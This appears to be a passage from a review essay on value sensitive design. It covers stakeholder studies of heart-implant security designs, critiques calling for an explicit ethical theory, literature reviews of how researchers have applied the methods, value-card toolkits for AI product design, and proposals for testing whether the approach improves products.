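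Offering patients a choice makes work for other people. Denning and colleagues pointed out that emergency staff would lose time finding out which system a patient had, and that hospitals would need more equipment and training. In a follow-up in *CPS*, Denning, Kramer and colleagues (2014) presented six designs to 24 medical providers, including cardiologists, nurses and an emergency physician. A quarter of them disliked the hand-held device that no patient had disliked. One concern was that every medical centre would need one ready for emergencies. More than half disliked the ultraviolet tattoo. The emergency wristband did best, with 58% liking it and 17% disliking it.

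Every design in the follow-up had at least 17% against it, so a strict threshold of 7 to 10% for dislikes would have eliminated all six. The researchers instead looked for designs with high approval and low disapproval. This was reasonable but left more to their judgement than a fixed threshold would have.

### Changing the rules with the technology

Some providers noted that emergency staff would need training to know to remove the wristband. The training is not part of the device, but without it the device could be dangerous. In the method called co-evolution of technology and social structure, designers develop the technology together with such arrangements, which may include laws, company policies and social norms.

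The survey's main example is a project by Jessica Miller and colleagues (2007) at a large software company. They developed groupware, or software for collaboration, that let employees share code and knowledge. Friedman and colleagues describe it as an attempt to balance reputation, privacy and awareness. Employees who asked questions and those who contributed material both had reputations to protect.

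The team applied value dams and flows to both technical features, such as anonymous posts and feedback about how often people used the system, and management policies, such as whether contributors would get credit in their annual performance reviews.

A team has good reason to choose features and policies together, because a feature's effects depend on the policy for using it. Anonymous posting protects an employee who asks a basic question, but it also prevents a manager from rewarding a contributor whose name is hidden. An employee may welcome a count of how often colleagues use her code until she learns that her manager will use the count to rank her, so she could not give the team a useful answer if it asked about the count alone.

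This approach requires someone with the power to change the rules. The groupware project suited the method because a company can rewrite its own review policy. The maker of a doorbell camera, by contrast, has little control over privacy law or what neighbours consider polite.

### Do people's answers settle what is right?

A team that counts dislikes gives the same weight to a patient who finds a wristband ugly as to one who associates a tattoo with a concentration camp. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objects more generally that asking stakeholders for their values does not separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims", as Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Design Patterns for the Common Good*. Stakeholders' answers describe what they want, which may differ from what they ought to want. Manders-Huits and two other critics, Naomi Jacobs and Alina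 Huldtgren, conclude that value sensitive design needs an explicit ethical theory.

In the heart-implant study, ten of the 12 patients with usable answers were not worried that someone might change their device's settings without permission. This finding alone does not establish whether a manufacturer may leave the device unprotected, because that also depends on what manufacturers owe to patients.

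The survey contains material for a reply. Its definition of a value emphasizes ethics and morality, and it advises designers to base the criteria for each value on philosophical work. In the model for informed consent, for example, a choice must be voluntary even if no interviewee mentions this. A project's stated values, such as UrbanSim's commitment to even-handedness, can also limit what is open to a vote. The plaza team's coding manual also separates some preferences from moral reasons by putting enjoyment of people-watching under personal interest and a complaint about secrecy under informed consent.

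This answers part of the objection, because researchers who ask why and sort the answers carefully can often distinguish a whim from a moral reason. But they still need a way to decide which moral reason should prevail when security conflicts with privacy. The project's stated values may not help, because a public process can produce an unfair aim, such as a transport plan that neglects people without cars. The definition of values is also loose, since it starts with whatever is important to people and only then adds a focus on ethics. In the value dams and flows method, the team also counts objections without necessarily considering the reasons for them.

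A team could fix that last weakness by examining the reasons first and rejecting any option that wrongs someone, however popular. But the team would then have to say what counts as a wrong, which is the kind of commitment the critics ask for.

An explicit theory would bring its own disputes. Conwill and colleagues used Catholic Social Teaching, the part of Catholic doctrine concerned with human dignity and the common good, to identify seven design patterns for social media. The 24 technology researchers and practitioners they interviewed generally agreed that the patterns embodied the intended virtues. A team that did the same would have to justify its choice of tradition to users who hold another. The choice of theory can also change the decision. In the message-board example, someone who wanted the greatest total benefit might accept option C, while someone who put equal access first would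 reject it. Even so, others can argue with a named theory in a way they can't with a 7% threshold.

The field's founders regard these questions as unsettled. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) include value tensions and the prioritising of values among eight "grand challenges" for value sensitive design. They developed the list at a workshop in Leiden in 2016, and Friedman and Hendry name Manders-Huits, Jacobs and Huldtgren among the participants.

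## Evidence on how the methods are used and whether they help

A team can settle on an ethical theory and still wonder whether value sensitive design is worth its time. That depends on whether designers use the methods, whether they use them as Friedman and colleagues describe, and whether the technology turns out better as a result. One of these doesn't imply the others. For example, a company that sells doorbell cameras could hold an Envisioning Cards session every month without changing the product.

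### What the inventors' case studies show

Most of the case studies in the survey were written by the inventors of the method being studied. Such a study shows that the method can work at least once when experienced people use it, and often describes the results in useful detail. The plaza study, for example, found that some people minded one viewer nearby more than thousands of viewers, but it did not show whether an ordinary questionnaire would have found the same thing.

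At first the field mainly needed a working example. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, recall that many people once claimed designers could not deal with values explicitly during technical work. Researchers answered with "proof-of-concept" projects such as the cookie work, offering the finished design and the account of how the team made it as evidence of success. This evidence shows that designers can deal with values explicitly, but not whether a team without the methods would have done as well, because the cookie project had no second team redesigning the same browser in the ordinary way.

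A method's inventors also have advantages that other users lack. They know things about the method that they never wrote down, want it to succeed, and choose which projects to publish. Friedman and colleagues concede that collections of design case studies typically contain only successes, and ask researchers to add failures.

The inventors of these methods have reported some results that are inconvenient for them, which counts in their favour. For example, Denning and colleagues reported that some medical staff objected to a heart-implant design that patients had accepted, so the earlier result had depended heavily on whom the researchers asked.

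### How researchers used the approach up to 2016

Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, examined what researchers reported doing between 1996 and 2016. They searched four academic libraries, added every paper on the lab's website, and found 219 papers. Of these, 106 came from neighbouring fields such as responsible innovation and contained no conceptual, empirical or technical investigation. Another 63 only analysed values as ideas, 22 discussed particular methods, and 11 proposed extensions. In the remaining 17, researchers developed technology using all three kinds of investigation. The number of works that mention value sensitive design is therefore a poor guide to how often researchers use it to develop technology.

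Friedman or Borning, both inventors of the methods, co-authored nine of these 17 projects, including the studies of cookies, parental tracking and groupware, so the evidence is only partly independent. Including the lab's own list of papers probably raised that share.

| What the researchers reported | Projects out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A specific or reproducible way of identifying stakeholders | 3 |
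| Going back and forth between investigations | 4 |
| Demographic details of the participants | 7 |
| Possible value tensions | 7 |
| Possible harms and benefits | 9 |
| Empirical methods in enough detail to repeat | 11 |
| Technical measures to address the values | 17 |

The low figures at the top are for steps that Friedman and colleagues treat as central. Three projects had a clear way of finding stakeholders. One team brainstormed, another read earlier work and interviewed people, and the third listed the roles people would have in relation to the system. Only the groupware team proposed a structured, reproducible method for value tensions, called value dams and flows. Winkler and Spiekermann could not tell how researchers in the other six projects that recognised tensions had resolved them.

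All 17 teams proposed technical measures, but 11 did so by matching values to features of existing technology, such as encryption for security, relying mostly on their own knowledge. At this step, designers' own preferences can easily influence the design again, even after the team has carefully consulted other people.

These counts cover only what people wrote down. A team may have returned to its interviews several times and then shortened its account to fit a conference paper. Still, readers can't repeat a step that a paper leaves out, and the omission most hurts newcomers who have no experienced colleague to ask.

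Every paper in the review also predates the November 2017 survey, so the figures show why researchers needed a guide but not whether the survey helped. Winkler and Spiekermann recommend the survey as a good overview but still conclude that newcomers lack guidance. They ask experienced researchers for best practices and evaluations of their long-term effects.

### Whether practice has changed since

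Cociancig and Heuer report in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a 2023 review by Gerdes and Frandsen found that researchers often neglected technical investigations. If so, the survey had not ended this neglect by 2023.

Cociancig and Heuer did not find the same neglect in their own review of work on AI. From 474 publications dated 2000 to 2024, they kept 37 that applied the approach to AI without altering it. Of these, 21 used all three kinds of investigation.

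The rise from 17 out of 219 to 21 out of 37 may overstate progress, because the reviewers chose their papers differently. Cociancig and Heuer excluded papers that mention the approach without applying it, a group that made up nearly half of the earlier total. The technical work in the studies they reviewed also often consisted of translating values into design requirements. Writing "the system must respect autonomy" in a list of requirements is much less work than building a working browser feature. Few researchers explained how they had translated the values, and one team admitted that more than one translation is usually possible.

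In other respects, practice appears no better than before. Only one of the 37 studies reported repeating a design phase, but Cociancig and Heuer also mention several teams that refined prototypes after feedback, so the count depends on how iteration is defined. Researchers often named "stakeholder analysis" as a step but rarely explained how they did it. They also seldom used an explicit method for value tensions, though one team asked people to rate the importance of values on scales and then ranked the results. Value dams and flows had evidently not become a standard step, at least in work on AI.

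Most of the values in the 37 studies came from the literature or the researchers' own framework, and fewer came from the people affected. Autonomy appeared in 17 studies and privacy in 15, but universal usability, which is on Friedman's list of values, appeared in none. A team that starts from the familiar values when designing a voice assistant may never ask whether it understands people with a speech impairment.

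In *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, Long, Novak and Walsh (2025) looked for elements of the approach even where researchers had not mentioned it by name. They started with 819 publications from 2022 to January 2024 and found nine that qualified. Nine out of 819 is not a fair measure of adoption, because "value" and "design" are common words in medical papers. Six of the nine dealt with identifying values and only two with prototypes. Most concerned trust, autonomy and other matters between individuals or within a profession, and few concerned equity or the welfare of an organisation's staff.

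One of the nine shows the approach in use far from Seattle. A Danish team designing a tracking app for people with dementia held workshops about what the app should do. The 41 participants included people with dementia, their relatives and local authorities.

*Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) describes value sensitive design as arguably the most mature way to bring human values into software engineering, and credits it with leading to a standard from the IEEE, an international engineering body. The standard is evidence of influence, but a company can cite it without changing its products. The same paper mentions a systematic review that found only two studies on how to turn abstract values into concrete requirements, the step that Cociancig and Heuer found poorly explained.

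### Power and the workplace

A team can follow every method carefully and still have no effect on what a company sells. In the grand challenges paper's section on power, Borning, Nathan, Winkler and other researchers from the Leiden workshop wrote that value sensitive design had not directly addressed the subject. They said many projects had assumed that company policies, the law and the researchers' own practices would support "doing the right thing".

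Suppose a team learns that neighbours object to a doorbell camera and designs a mask that hides the pavement. However good the team's interviews were, a sales manager could still remove the mask because customers like a wider view. The group at Leiden wanted researchers to recognise when outside forces make a change impossible. It also wanted them to examine their own power, since they decide which stakeholders to hear and what counts as a finding.

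Another group, which included Spiekermann and Huldtgren, said companies would need concrete guidelines for each stage of design, a better fit with existing engineering practice, and a clear account of who is responsible for what. They also wondered whether companies needed a "chief value officer". Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) argue that it remains uncertain whether value sensitive design can guide governments' binding decisions about data-sharing systems when people hold different values and officials must answer for the choice.

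### Recent tools and studies with designers

In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) tried to fit this kind of reflection into designers' ordinary work. Their kit builds on the Envisioning Cards, the lab's deck of discussion prompts. It has 24 value-harm cards, 14 on good experiences a design can enable and 10 on harms it should guard against. Designers place cards side by side to expose a conflict. It also includes a library of eight things AI can do, such as forecast or generate, and a chart on which designers place a product idea in relation to two values.

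The researchers first showed videos of an early version to 30 designers, who rated it on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.47 for usefulness but 5.57 for likelihood of adopting it. These ratings are reactions to a demonstration. The lower rating for adoption fits with the designers' comments, since 26 of the 30 hesitated to adopt a tool that would take them away from their usual software. The researchers moved the kit into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use, and removed sliders for scoring each value, which 21 participants had found arbitrary.

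Twelve designers then used the new version in sessions of about 90 minutes, spending half the time designing an AI product for students or city residents. One had planned a feature that would suggest a break whenever it detected stress in a student. After putting the autonomy card next to one about creativity, the designer saw that the feature took a choice away from the student, and restructured the whole idea. Another had given every resident a personalised neighbourhood feed, then added a shared one so that people would still see the same neighbourhood. Eleven of the 12 came up with specific features only after using the cards.

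The sessions are good evidence that designers changed their ideas, but weaker evidence that the cards caused the changes, because there was no comparison group. The written brief also asked designers to centre their work on values such as autonomy and well-being, so some might have reconsidered the stress detector after another twenty minutes with the brief alone.

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues also found that designers who came across harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 substantial revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who came across them later. The researchers do not report assigning people to the two groups at random. Designers who turned to the cards early may have been more willing to change their minds, and they had more time left to revise. The averages are also odd, because whole-number counts from 12 or fewer people cannot produce either figure.

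More revisions don't necessarily make a better product, either. The designers produced only concepts, so no student used the original or the revised stress detector. The researchers acknowledge that their participants were probably already inclined to reflect, and that a team with a tight deadline might find the cards a burden.

Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) used a form of stakeholder analysis to prepare their study, *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*. They listed the direct stakeholders, who use AI design tools, and the indirect stakeholders, whom the resulting designs may affect. They then worked out which values mattered to each group and where these might conflict. The analysis helped them choose which values to offer participants and what to ask in interviews, but they didn't test whether it led to better questions than they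 would have written without it.

The 18 designers in that study each chose one value and spent 20 minutes developing an idea with the help of generative AI. The researchers stress that this was not a value sensitive design process, but it does show that naming a value may do little by itself to guide a design. Sixteen of the 18 struggled to turn their value into concrete ideas, though all 18 would have passed an evaluation that checked only whether they had named one. Efficiency was the most popular choice, and many of the sketches labelled with it resembled the workflow tools that generative AI readily suggests. One designer accepted suggestions because they seemed to match the chosen value, and realised only later that they had left other possibilities unexplored.

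### How researchers could test the effect on products

In the grand challenges paper, Friedman and Pieter Vermaas suggest several ways to evaluate value sensitive design as a whole. Researchers could show that it produces designs that support moral values in many fields, or that it succeeds on projects where standard methods have failed. But a second attempt benefits from hindsight, so its success might owe little to the method. They also suggest convincing particular audiences that the approach works, though this would measure persuasion more than effectiveness.

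In 2021 Friedman and Vermaas suggested finding out whether stakeholders consider the results of value sensitive design more acceptable than those of a standard design process. This is their most useful proposal, but they cited no example of it. Acceptability is an imperfect measure because people can accept a product that treats someone else badly, so researchers would have to ask indirect stakeholders as well as users, and check for specific harms.

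Such a comparison would also help show whether a poor design was due to the method or to the designer's lack of skill. If researchers gave the same brief to 40 teams and chose 20 at random to use the methods, skilled and unskilled designers would probably be spread fairly evenly between the groups. The other 20 teams would need the same amount of time, because extra time to think might improve a design even without the cards.

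Building forty finished products would be expensive, but researchers could test some of the methods on a much smaller scale. To test the model of informed consent, half the teams could write a cookie notice using its design principles and half could write one as they normally would. Researchers could then show each visitor one of the notices and ask what they had agreed to.
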